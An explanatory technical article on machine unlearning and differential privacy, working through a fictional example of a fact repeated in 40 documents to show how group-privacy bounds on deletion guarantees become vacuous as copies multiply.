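# Group privacy and repeated hazardous content: how deletion guarantees weaken when a fact appears in many records

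## What a deletion guarantee promises, and for which unit

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained machine-learning model. The demand for it came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, and a company that has trained a model on those data has to work out what erasure means for the model. This is harder than deleting a file from a disk. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and each training example has slightly shifted many of them, so nobody can point to where any one example is stored.

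One newer use of unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Developers train language models on trillions of words, much of it from the web, and some of that text is hazardous.

Retraining a model from scratch without the offending text would remove that text's influence, but for a large model this is far too expensive to repeat at every request. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper procedures with a proof that the result is close to what retraining would have given. Each proof covers a particular unit, such as one training document or a specified list of documents. But a fact on the web rarely stays in one document. It also appears in copies, edited copies, paraphrases and texts whose authors discovered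 it independently. The more places it appears, the less a proof about single documents shows about whether the model can supply it.

### Differential privacy and its unit

Most of these proofs borrow from differential privacy, a definition first developed for confidential databases. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, models a database as a collection of rows, one per person, and compares pairs of databases that are identical except that one has an extra row. Such pairs are called *neighbouring datasets*. The row is the *record*, the unit for which the guarantee holds, and in a text corpus it might be one document.

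Training involves chance. The software picks random starting weights, draws the examples in random order and, in private training, adds random noise on purpose. One dataset can therefore lead to many different models, and it makes sense to ask how probable it is that training ends in a model with some given property. Write A for the training procedure, D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, and S for any set of possible models. The procedure has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

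Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair, whichever of the two is the larger, and for every S. The parameter ε limits the factor by which one record can change a probability, and δ is a small amount of probability that the limit does not cover. Smaller values are stronger. Dwork's 2011 version has no δ at all, which makes it stricter: an outcome that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on its neighbour too.

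Suppose S is the set of all models that answer a certain question correctly, and that without a particular document, one training run in a thousand would produce such a model by luck. Adding the document can multiply that rate by at most e^ε, plus δ. Ignoring δ, the limit is about 7.4 in a thousand if ε is 2, and about 1.1 in a thousand if ε is 0.1. This holds whatever the document contains and whatever else an attacker knows.

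Developers usually get such a guarantee for a neural network by changing the training loop. At each step, the software computes how each record in the batch would push the weights, shrinks any push that exceeds a fixed size, adds the pushes together and mixes in enough noise to mask any one of them. Because the cap applies to each record separately, forty records that push in the same direction can have a combined push of up to forty times the cap.

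The definition doesn't specify what a record is, so whoever applies it has to choose. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that earlier work on text had used units ranging from single words to sentences, whole documents and all the text that one user wrote. The choice can also be more technical. Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team's software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together into one. It also draws on some sources more heavily than others, so a single document can enter the training mixture up to seven times. If that produces two identical sequences,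 the guarantee treats them as two units.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning carries the same idea over to deletion. *Certified removal*, as *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced it, means that nobody can distinguish a model after deletion from a model that never observed the deleted data. The records in a deletion request are the *forget set*, here F. The model that would result from training again on everything else, A(D ∖ F), is the *reference model*. An unlearning procedure U takes the existing model, the forget set and the dataset, and returns a new model. It gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set of models S,

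Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

Versions of the guarantee differ in how large the forget set F may be. *Hard to Forget* (2021) states the condition for one deleted record, and in one direction only. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) allows removal requests for any training datapoint, and its formal definition covers requests up to a fixed number of points. In every version the forget set determines the reference model, so whoever writes the deletion request also chooses the model used to judge whether the deletion succeeded.

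A model trained with differential privacy already meets the condition for a single record. If F contains one record, z, then D and D ∖ {z} are neighbouring datasets, and differential privacy ensures that A(D) is close to the reference model, A(D ∖ {z}). U can therefore return the old model unchanged. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) makes this argument with the unlearning step set to the identity function, and *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) states it as a formal proposition. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) call this passive unlearning, as opposed to active methods that update the model when a request comes in. They add that because the developer never releases a second model, no attacker can compare the versions from before and after the deletion to recover the deleted data.

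A company can receive a deletion request, do nothing, and still provably comply, because it already added noise during training. That noise makes the model less useful. The VaultGemma Team estimated that their model was about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

### A record is not a fact

Suppose that 40 documents in a training corpus say that the harbour bell in the fictional town of Vellin weighs 412 kilograms. Fifteen of them are the same local newspaper article, the original and 14 exact copies on other sites. Another 10 are edited reposts of the article, with a new headline, a missing paragraph or added advertising. Ten more are paraphrases by people who had read the article, in forum answers, travel guides and the like. The remaining 5 do not draw on the article. They are the foundry's ledger, a ship's cargo list, a crane operator's log, an insurer's survey and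 a restorer's report, and somebody weighed the bell for each one.

Take one document as one record. The 40 documents are then the *group* for this fact, meaning all the training records that carry it, whatever their wording, and the group size k is 40. (With VaultGemma's preparation of the data the count could come out quite differently. Seven draws of each document would make 280 appearances, while packing could put two short reposts into one sequence.)

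A per-record guarantee with ε = 2 allows the probability of any outcome to change by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4 when one document is removed. Suppose that 99 of every 100 training runs on all 40 documents produce a model that gives the bell's weight correctly, and that 98 of every 100 do so without the foundry's ledger. Removing the ledger changes the rate of correct answers by a factor of about 1.01 and doubles the rate of wrong answers, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Both changes are well within the limit, so on this question the guarantee holds for the ledger. By the same reasoning, it holds for each of the other 39 documents, even though the model gives the bell's weight correctly nearly every time.

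Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain, in a Google Research post also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences contain relevant information. The model's test results fit that account. VaultGemma scored about 11 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, against 40 for Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of similar size and 6 for the older GPT-2. Most of its correct answers presumably rely on facts that many sequences share, because the bound allows any single sequence so little influence on the model.

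Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data. Without privacy noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact needed 60 appearances. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60. Repetition does help a model learn facts despite the noise, but heavy noise can block even facts that are repeated many times. The formal guarantee explains little of this protection, because an ε of 13 allows a single record to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 400,000. The protection came from how one small model behaved under noise, which a developer cannot certify.

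### Why hazardous content is a different problem

Dwork explains the purpose of differential privacy with a story about Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up even if her data had not been in the study, so her participation did not cause the harm. Differential privacy aims to protect people like Mary from harms caused by taking part in a study. It deliberately preserves the study's conclusions, even when they lead to harm, because the purpose of a medical study is to learn them.

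The harm from hazardous content comes from the fact itself. If the weight of the Vellin bell were dangerous to know, nobody would care whether the crane operator's log had been in the training data, or whether an outsider could detect that it had. The aim would be a model that cannot supply the weight. Differential privacy hides who contributed but still lets a model learn what many contributors agree on, including a hazardous fact with 40 sources. Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly treat deleting a user's data and removing dangerous knowledge as separate problems, and would reserve the word "unlearning" for the latter.

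Personal data can also be harder to delimit than Mary's row in a table. Brown and colleagues describe Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce, after which Bob tells Charlie. Deleting every message Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages. They also cite the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that stayed secret while some 300 journalists discussed them among themselves for a year before publication. They write that one would like "secret-level" differential privacy, where the unit is the piece of information itself. But that would require knowing where a secret begins and ends in running text, and differential privacy was attractive partly because it avoided this question. A guarantee for a hazardous fact needs the same kind of unit and runs into the same difficulty.

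### Deleting all of the group, or some of it

Suppose somebody finds all 40 documents about the bell and puts them all in the forget set. The reference model is then the right one, since its training data doesn't include the bell's weight, but it is harder to guarantee that the unlearned model stays close to it. A per-record guarantee weakens when it is extended to k records (without δ, the standard bound goes from ε to kε), so a developer who relies on passive unlearning has a looser bound with every extra copy. To keep ε the same, the developer has to add noise, which reduces accuracy, or do more computation, which costs money. A model can unlearn only a limited number of points without losing accuracy. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, establish how large this number, called the deletion capacity, can be for methods based on differential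 privacy.

Suppose instead that the search finds only the 15 copies and the 10 edited reposts, which share most of their wording, and misses the 10 paraphrases and the 5 independent reports. The forget set then has 25 records. Unlearning can succeed completely, with arbitrarily small ε and δ, and the certificate will be valid. But the reference model's training data now includes the other 15 documents. If those are enough for it to learn the weight of the bell, a model that closely matches it will also give the weight. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the standard definition removes only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set, and 25 documents that repeat what 15 others contain may have added very little.

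A real deletion request can easily run into both problems. The 25 records are a group, so the developer has to accept either a bound for 25 records or the trade-offs of a tighter one. Either way, the comparison is with a model trained on the foundry's ledger.

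## How the bound weakens as the number of copies grows

A privacy guarantee for single records implies a weaker one for any group of k records, which researchers call *group privacy*. This covers all 40 documents about the Vellin bell without a new proof, but the guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. At the privacy settings of a real, carefully trained model, the standard version guarantees nothing once the group reaches 13 records, and for a question such as the weight of a bell it stops being useful well before that.

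### Removing one record at a time

We remove the k documents from the full training dataset, D₀, one at a time, producing D₁, D₂, and so on until D_k, which contains none of them. D₀ and D_k may differ in many records, but each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the per-record guarantee applies to each consecutive pair.

Fix any set S of models, for example all those that give the bell's weight correctly, and write Pᵢ for the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model in S. The first two links give

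P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ

P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + e^ε × δ + δ

Every further link adds another factor of e^ε in front of the probability and another term to the sum behind it. After k links,

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × P_k + δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The bracket is a geometric series, and its sum is (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A procedure that has (ε, δ)-differential privacy for single records therefore has (kε, δ_k)-differential privacy for groups of k records, where

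δ_k = δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states the result in this form, as a limit on the probability of any outcome. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) calls the result well known and simple to prove, and gives it for any definition of neighbouring datasets. It therefore applies whether a record is a document, a training sequence or everything one user wrote.

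A looser bound that is easier to remember is also common. Each of the k terms in the bracket is at most e^(kε), so their sum is at most k × e^(kε), and δ_k is at most k × e^(kε) × δ.

δ grows much faster than ε because, in the substitution step, the δ from the last link passes through all the earlier links, and each of them multiplies it by e^ε. If ε is close to zero, this hardly matters, and δ_k is roughly k times δ. If ε is 2, each extra link multiplies the last term in δ_k by about 7.4.

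ε grows linearly with the number of copies, to kε, but because it is an exponent, the factor by which a probability may change grows exponentially. Going from five copies to ten doubles kε from 10 to 20 and raises that factor from 22,000 to 490 million. Ignoring δ, the same factor limits how much seeing the finished model can shift an observer's odds that the group was in the training data. An observer who starts at even odds could end at 22,000 to one with five copies and 490 million to one with ten.

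The table below starts from ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values that *VaultGemma* reports for one training sequence.

| Copies (k) | kε | Permitted factor e^(kε) | δ_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 490 million | 0.008 |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion | 0.06 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
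| 13 | 26 | 200 billion | 3.4 |
| 40 | 80 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | about 10²⁴ |

At 13 copies, δ_k exceeds 1. No probability can exceed 1, so every possible model satisfies the inequality, whatever its training data, and the bound is *vacuous*. The looser formula gives 0.53 at ten copies and passes 1 at eleven, so a developer who used it would discard the bound two copies too early. Both versions are vacuous for the 15 exact copies of the newspaper article, let alone the 40 documents about the bell.

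δ starts at about one in ten billion but grows exponentially with the number of copies, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, give the general rule that group privacy becomes vacuous when k is of the order of log(1/δ)/ε, which is about 11.5 here. Because this ratio depends on the logarithm of δ, making the starting δ a thousand times smaller would raise the limit by only three or four copies, while halving ε would roughly double it.

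### From the guarantee to the fact

The inequality can be read as a statement about knowledge. Let S be the event that the trained model states the fact when somebody asks for it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so this event depends on chance in the answer as well as chance in the training. That causes no difficulty. Differential privacy survives any further processing of the model that doesn't go back to the training data, and asking a question is processing of that kind. So

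P(the trained model states the fact) ≤ e^(kε) × P(a model trained without the group states it) + δ_k

The probability on the right is how often a model that never saw any of the k records would still give the right answer, by luck or by inference from other things it has learned. Suppose this happens once in a million attempts.

| Copies (k) | Upper bound on the probability that the model states the fact |
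|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | 120% (vacuous) |

If a fact appears in only one document, the chance that the model repeats it stays below one in a hundred thousand, even if the document states it in plain words. With five copies the limit rises to about one in fifty, which a developer might still accept for a harmless fact but probably not for a dangerous one. With seven copies the formula no longer rules out any probability. The factor e^(kε) causes this weakening; δ_k is still only 0.00002 at seven copies.

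The bound becomes vacuous at about ln(1/p)/ε copies, where p is the guessing rate. For p = one in a million and ε = 2, that is 6.9 copies. The guarantee covers fewer copies when a fact is easier to guess. For example, a model that had learned only that bells like the one in Vellin weigh less than a tonne could guess that bell's weight to the kilogram about once in a thousand tries. At that rate and the same ε, the bound is 5% for two copies, 40% for three and vacuous for four.

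Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, study this bound in more detail. In their setup, an attacker can question the model any number of times before submitting a list of m candidate answers, and succeeds if the right one is on the list. The guessing rate must therefore apply to the whole list. With ten candidates, a rate of one in a million can become one in a hundred thousand, and the bound is vacuous at six copies. The guessing rate also takes into account everything the attacker knows from other sources, including the rest of the training corpus. If a paraphrase of the fact stays in the corpus, the guessing rate is higher and the bound is weaker from the start.

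The result can also be stated in bits, the usual measure of unpredictability. To keep an attacker's chance of success in m guesses below τ, a fact with k copies needs roughly k × ε × 1.44 + log₂(m/τ) bits, assuming δ = 0. With ε = 2, each copy adds 2.9 bits to the requirement. Forty copies, one guess and a 10% limit would require 119 bits, about as many as in a random 36-digit number. The weight of the bell, to the nearest kilogram, contains about 10. Differential privacy is therefore well suited to passwords and keys, which are long, random and rarely repeated, but much less suited to a short fact that appears in 40 documents.

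The 120% bound for seven copies can be tightened slightly, because the definition of differential privacy also applies to the event that the model *fails* to state the fact. One more copy can shrink the failure rate by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 here. With six copies the bound is 16%, so at least 84% of training runs fail. With seven, at least 84/7.4, or 11%, must still fail, which lowers the bound to 89%. The bound is 98% for eight copies and 99.8% for nine.

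Che and colleagues use the same pair of limits to calculate exactly how much k copies can raise any score between 0 and 1, again with δ = 0. For two copies and ε = 1, the maximum increase is 0.63, whereas the simple rule of replacing ε by kε gives 0.76. The simple rule's bound is never quite reached for two or more copies. Even with this correction, the guarantee offers little reassurance to someone worried about a hazardous fact, who learns only that the model will fail to supply it in at least 11% of training runs.

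### How private training works in practice

The chain argument uses only ε and δ, so its bound must cover even the worst procedure that satisfies the guarantee. Most developers use *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) or a close variant, and the details of that procedure permit tighter bounds.

DP-SGD is the training loop from the first section, which caps each record's push on the weights and adds noise. The push comes from the record's *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error on that record most quickly, and the software moves the weights the other way. *Clipping* shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit L to exactly that length. In the simplest version, each batch includes each record independently with probability q, and the noise comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation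 σ × L in every coordinate. With θᵢ for the weights after step i and η for the step size, one step is

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η × (sum of the clipped gradients + noise)

and training repeats it T times. The parameter σ, the noise multiplier, sets the strength of the privacy.

The generic conversion makes no use of the fact that the noise is Gaussian or that the batches are random. Both can help.

### What the shape of the noise is worth

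A training run with Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε at a smaller δ. If a developer reports only one pair, a reader has to assume the worst about the rest of the curve, including that the procedure might publish its training data outright with probability δ. In fact, Gaussian noise makes large leaks possible, but their probability falls steadily as their size increases.

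*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the whole curve with one number, μ. A procedure has μ-Gaussian differential privacy if using the finished model to tell two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as using a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 to tell whether its centre is 0 or μ. The paper describes a μ of 0.5 or less as reasonably private and a μ of 3 as basically non-private, with almost nothing left of the guarantee at 6.

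For a group of k records, μ becomes kμ. Suppose, for example, that the procedure adds noise once to a total. Each record can move the total by a fixed amount, so k records can move it k times as far, while the noise stays as wide as before.

For comparison with the tables above, consider a procedure that adds Gaussian noise once and just meets ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the paper's conversion formula, its μ is about 0.33. μ rises to about 1 with three copies, 3 with nine and 6 with 18. DP-SGD has its own curve, so these figures illustrate the effect and don't describe any real model.

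Che and colleagues give the matching bound for knowledge. They find the point on the standard normal curve that has the guessing rate as the probability to its left, move kμ to the right and read off the new probability. For a guessing rate of one in a million, the bound is 0.7% at seven copies, where the generic formula no longer gives a guarantee. It rises to 7% at ten copies, 59% at 15 and 97% at 20. The Gaussian calculation therefore extends the guarantee from about six copies to between ten and 15, which is still short of the 40 copies in the bell example.

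Bun and Steinke use a related measure called *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which uses a parameter ρ to limit the privacy loss. This loss is the logarithm of the factor by which one record changes the probability of the model that training produced. Under this definition, the loss behaves roughly like a normal random variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For a group of k records, ρ becomes k²ρ. Bun and Steinke prove that this bound is tight because the Gaussian mechanism reaches it.

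The square looks worse than the k in kμ, but the two rules agree. For Gaussian noise ρ is μ²/2, so multiplying μ by k multiplies ρ by k². To get back to the usual parameters, Bun and Steinke convert ρ to

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

for any δ one likes. A ρ of 0.042 corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ten copies raise ρ to 4.2, which gives an ε of 23.8 at the same δ. The generic conversion gave an ε of 20, which looks better, but its δ had grown to 0.008, about 76 million times its starting value. In the zero-concentrated version δ can stay where it was, and ε takes all of the growth. At first ε grows almost in a straight line, because the square-root term dominates. In large groups the k²ρ term takes over, and at 40 copies ε is about 145.

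*Gaussian Differential Privacy* explains that a single pair of ε and δ contains too little information to describe how privacy changes for groups. If a developer publishes only one pair, outsiders can use only the generic conversion, with its limit of a dozen copies, even if the training run would support a better bound.

### What random batches are worth

The generic conversion also ignores how rarely members of a group end up in the same batch, because its chain argument doesn't account for how batches are sampled. If a training run includes each record in a batch with a small probability r, two given records appear together with probability r², which is far smaller. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) analyses the group and the sampling jointly, and gives tighter bounds than the classic conversion,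 including over many training steps.

Suppose a document has nine copies and each batch includes each record with probability 1/100. About 91% of batches contain none of the nine, 8% contain exactly one, and only 0.3% contain two or more. The group therefore has no influence in most steps, and when it does, the influence nearly always comes from a single record. Random batches don't reduce the number of appearances over the whole run, however. In 2,000 steps, one document appears about 20 times and nine copies appear about 180 times. The privacy loss should therefore grow roughly in proportion to k, without the sharp increase in δ.

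*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to compute the group privacy guarantee exactly, apart from rounding in the software. The number of group members in a batch follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. If j members are in the batch, their clipped gradients can shift the total by at most j × L. A single step therefore reveals no more about whether the group is in the training data than one draw reveals about which of two distributions produced it. The first is a bell curve centred at 0, and the second is a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, L, 2L and so on up to kL, weighted by the binomial probabilities. Software can calculate the distribution of the privacy loss for one step, combine it over T steps and find ε for any chosen δ.

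Ganesh tested the method on a common benchmark, a 2,000-step run on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with q = 1/100 and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶. For comparison, he plotted the looser generic conversion and a lower limit, a straight line equal to k times the ε for a single record. His exact ε stayed close to the straight line even at about 50, while the generic conversion grew exponentially over the same range.

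With σ = 1, the existing software (a tool in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library) also reported an infinite ε for every group of nine or more records, although the training run's actual privacy loss was finite. To certify δ = 10⁻⁶ for nine records, the looser conversion needs a per-record δ smaller by a factor of 9 × e^(9ε). If ε is 3, that per-record δ is already about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is small enough to cause numerical errors in the program. Ganesh's method doesn't need such a small δ, and for nine records it gave a finite ε near the straight line.

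This is an improvement, but the bound can still be very weak. An ε of 50 permits a probability to change by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. With that ε and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the inequality is vacuous for any fact that a model could guess more often than about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Ganesh's calculation gives at best linear growth in ε, so the factor by which a probability may change still grows exponentially with the number of copies.

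In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) examine how much noise a developer must add to give a whole group a chosen privacy guarantee. They measure privacy loss with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is popular for DP-SGD because the losses from successive steps add up. Under the standard rule for groups, privacy loss triples each time the group doubles in size, so the loss for a group of k records is about k^1.58 times the loss for one record. The rule works only for powers of two, so a developer with 33 copies has to use the bound for 64.

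Jiang and colleagues calculate the privacy loss for a group of k records directly, again by averaging over the number of members that land in a batch. This improves on the doubling rule by a factor of about k^0.58. For plain Gaussian noise, under the same accounting, the privacy loss only has to double when the group doubles, so the doubling rule overestimates it by a further factor of 1.5 each time. For 64 records, or six doublings, the improvement is 1.5^6, or about 11, though a more exact estimate in one of their footnotes is half of that. They describe the improvement as a reduction in noise, but in their theorem it is a reduction in privacy loss at a given noise level. The theorem also requires that the noise grow in proportion to k and that a batch contain more than one member of the group on average.

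In several of their settings, the direct calculation required less than a tenth of the noise that the doubling rule did. When they trained image classifiers with a guarantee of ε = 4 for the whole group, the two methods performed about equally well for groups of up to 16, but the direct calculation gave clearly more accurate models for groups of 32 or more. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, the doubling rule required so much noise for the larger groups that the network did little better than guessing among the ten categories.

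Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, and conclude from it that noise must grow in proportion to the size of the group. Better accounting lets a developer avoid adding unnecessary noise, but a guarantee for 40 records still requires more noise than an equally strong guarantee for one.

### Exact copies are the worst case

Even a better calculation can't remove the growth in k for DP-SGD in general, because in some training problems the group leaks exactly as much as the bound allows. These problems are uncomfortably similar to training on a repeated document.

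Ganesh's example has a single weight. Ordinary records have a gradient of zero, and the k records in the group each have a gradient of −1, whatever the value of the weight. When a batch contains j of them, their gradients add up to −j, the largest total in magnitude that clipping permits (with L = 1). Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same construction for their lower bound. One dataset contains only zeros and the other also contains m ones, and the procedure publishes the sum of a random sample plus noise. Che and colleagues reach their exact figure for k copies with a procedure that counts the copies and adds noise to the count. In all three cases the procedure is in effect a noisy counter, so k identical items change its count by k.

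The bounds can't rule out that all the gradients point the same way. Two gradients of length L add up to a gradient of length 2L, the maximum, only when they point in the same direction. If each document is one record, exact copies in the same batch have identical gradients, because the software computes the same function of the same text at the same weights. Clipping shortens these gradients equally and doesn't change their direction. Under these conditions, the 15 copies of the Vellin newspaper article have exactly parallel gradients. The paraphrases and the foundry's ledger share only part of their content with the article, so their gradients presumably point in partly different directions.

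Real training still differs from the worst case in Ganesh's example, where the gradients have full length at every step and never change direction. A language model that has begun to learn a text makes smaller errors on it, so later gradients may be too short to be clipped. Their direction can also shift as the weights change. These differences probably reduce the influence of a repeated document, but a developer can't account for them in the guarantee without proving something about the particular model and data.

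Ganesh's result is also exact only if the attacker sees the weights after every step. Most developers publish only the final model, but Ganesh conjectures that this improves privacy only marginally, and perhaps not at all, for general non-convex problems, a class that includes neural networks. To his knowledge, every proof of an improvement needs further assumptions, such as a bowl-shaped error function.

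### A vacuous bound doesn't show that the model learned the fact

These results are all upper limits. When the limit passes 100%, the guarantee no longer rules out that the model has learned the fact, but the model may still not have learned it.

A training procedure that ignores its data and returns random weights satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and therefore also with the looser guarantee ε = 2. Somebody who knew only that ε = 2 held would correctly calculate that the bound is vacuous at seven copies, but the model would contain no information about the bell, however many copies were in the data.

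Experiments with real models show the same gap. In the work by Ramesh and colleagues, GPT-2 failed to learn the invented capitals at ε = 13. Each of these facts appeared 60 times per pass through the data, or 900 times over the 15 passes. If each of the 60 appearances counts as one record, the group bound has an ε of 780, which permits a probability to change by a factor of more than 10³³⁰.

Che and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410m, a small open language model. They planted up to eight copies of test strings in its fine-tuning data and trained it with a private method closely related to DP-SGD, at values of ε from 0.05 to 16. To measure memorisation, they compared how well the model predicted a string with and without that string in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was at most 0.006 in all 28 private settings, indistinguishable from zero, and they could not extract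 any of the strings. They point out that most of these results don't test the theory, because the bound allows much larger differences. At ε = 1 and one copy, it allows a difference of 0.46, and above ε = 4 it allows more than 0.96. The bound was tight enough to reveal a violation in only eight settings, all with very small ε, and they found no violations there.

They then repeated the training without any privacy noise. The measured memorisation was 0.007 for one copy, 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. The theoretical bound was 1 in every case. The bound had also been 1, to many decimal places, with eight copies and ε = 16, although that model showed no measurable memorisation.

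## Related records that are not copies

The bounds so far count every record in the group as a full copy. That suits the 15 identical versions of the Vellin newspaper article, but the other 25 documents about the bell overlap with it only in part. Several researchers have proposed replacing k, the number of copies, with a measure of how closely the records are related. Their methods require a model of how the records came to be related, and nobody has such a model for text from the web.

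### Why other people's records matter

A per-record guarantee limits what a model reveals about a record's content only if the records are independent of each other or the observer already knows all the other records.

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) shows that no method can both limit what an observer infers and give useful results without assuming something about how the data arose. In one of its examples, a friendship between members of two communities in a social network can lead to more friendships between the communities. A noisy count of these links may then reveal whether the original friendship existed, even if the data holder deletes it before counting. How much the count reveals depends on how the network grew.

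*Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) gives a numerical example. One record is a number a between 0 and 1, and another is b = 0.5a + 0.5r, where r is a random number. The data holder publishes a + b with enough noise to guarantee ε for each record. If a rises from 0 to 1, b rises by 0.5, so the sum moves by 1.5 instead of 1. Against an observer who knows how the numbers are related, the guarantee for a weakens from ε to 1.5ε. If ε is 2, the maximum factor by which changing a can alter the probability of any output rises from about 7.4 to about 20.

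### Adding up partial copies

Liu and colleagues turn this into a general rule, which they call *dependent differential privacy*. For records i and j, a *dependence coefficient* ρᵢⱼ measures how much a change in record i shows up through record j, as a fraction of the most that a change in j itself could show. It is 0 if j doesn't depend on i, 1 if i completely determines j, and 0.5 for a and b above. The coefficient of a record with itself is 1. If Δⱼ is the most that record j can move the published result, then a change in record i can move it, directly and through other records, by up to

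ρᵢ₁ × Δ₁ + ρᵢ₂ × Δ₂ + … + ρᵢₙ × Δₙ

and the data holder adds noise in proportion to the largest such sum for any record i.

If every record can move the result equally far, only the sum of the coefficients matters:

k_eff = ρᵢ₁ + ρᵢ₂ + … + ρᵢₙ

The *effective group size*, k_eff, is the number of full copies to which the related records are equivalent. The guarantee becomes k_eff × ε, where ordinary group privacy would give kε for k records. Liu and colleagues prove their rule for noisy answers to queries. A follow-up paper, *Dependent Differential Privacy for Correlated Data*, derives this kind of guarantee from ordinary differential privacy with a stronger parameter. How much stronger depends on how correlated the records are.

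For the Vellin bell, suppose that six of the ten paraphrases retell the whole article and four mention the weight only in passing. Starting from the original article, the sum might look like this:

| Documents | Number | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and exact copies | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Edited reposts | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Full paraphrases | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Passing mentions | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
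| Independent reports | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | | 28 |

These coefficients are only illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure them for web text. They hardly matter in this case, because the exact copies alone are enough to make the standard bound vacuous. With ε = 2 and a fact that a model could guess once in a million attempts, the bound becomes vacuous at seven copies, and there are more than seven exact copies here.

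The coefficients matter more when the group contains few copies. Without the 14 exact copies and the ten reposts, 16 documents remain, with an effective group size of 6. This limits the model's chance of stating the weight to at most 16%, whereas counting all 16 documents in full would give a vacuous bound. But if the right coefficient for a full paraphrase is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the effective group size is 7.2 and the bound is also vacuous. A developer would need to know the coefficients quite precisely to rely on the result.

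Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are hard to compute without a model of how the data arose. For their main test, on the locations of social network users, they took a formula from earlier work in which the chance of finding someone at a place falls with its distance from a friend. For a dataset of personal profiles and salaries, they linked people whose profiles had a similarity score above 0.8 and used the same formula. This may be reasonable for an experiment, but it isn't a sound basis for a certificate.

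Coefficients that are too high add unnecessary noise, while coefficients that are too low can break the guarantee. When Liu and colleagues deliberately set theirs 10% or 20% too low, little extra information leaked. With web text, however, the error could be much larger without anyone noticing. Experiments on how much near-duplicates add to memorisation can suggest values for a particular model, but they give averages, not upper limits.

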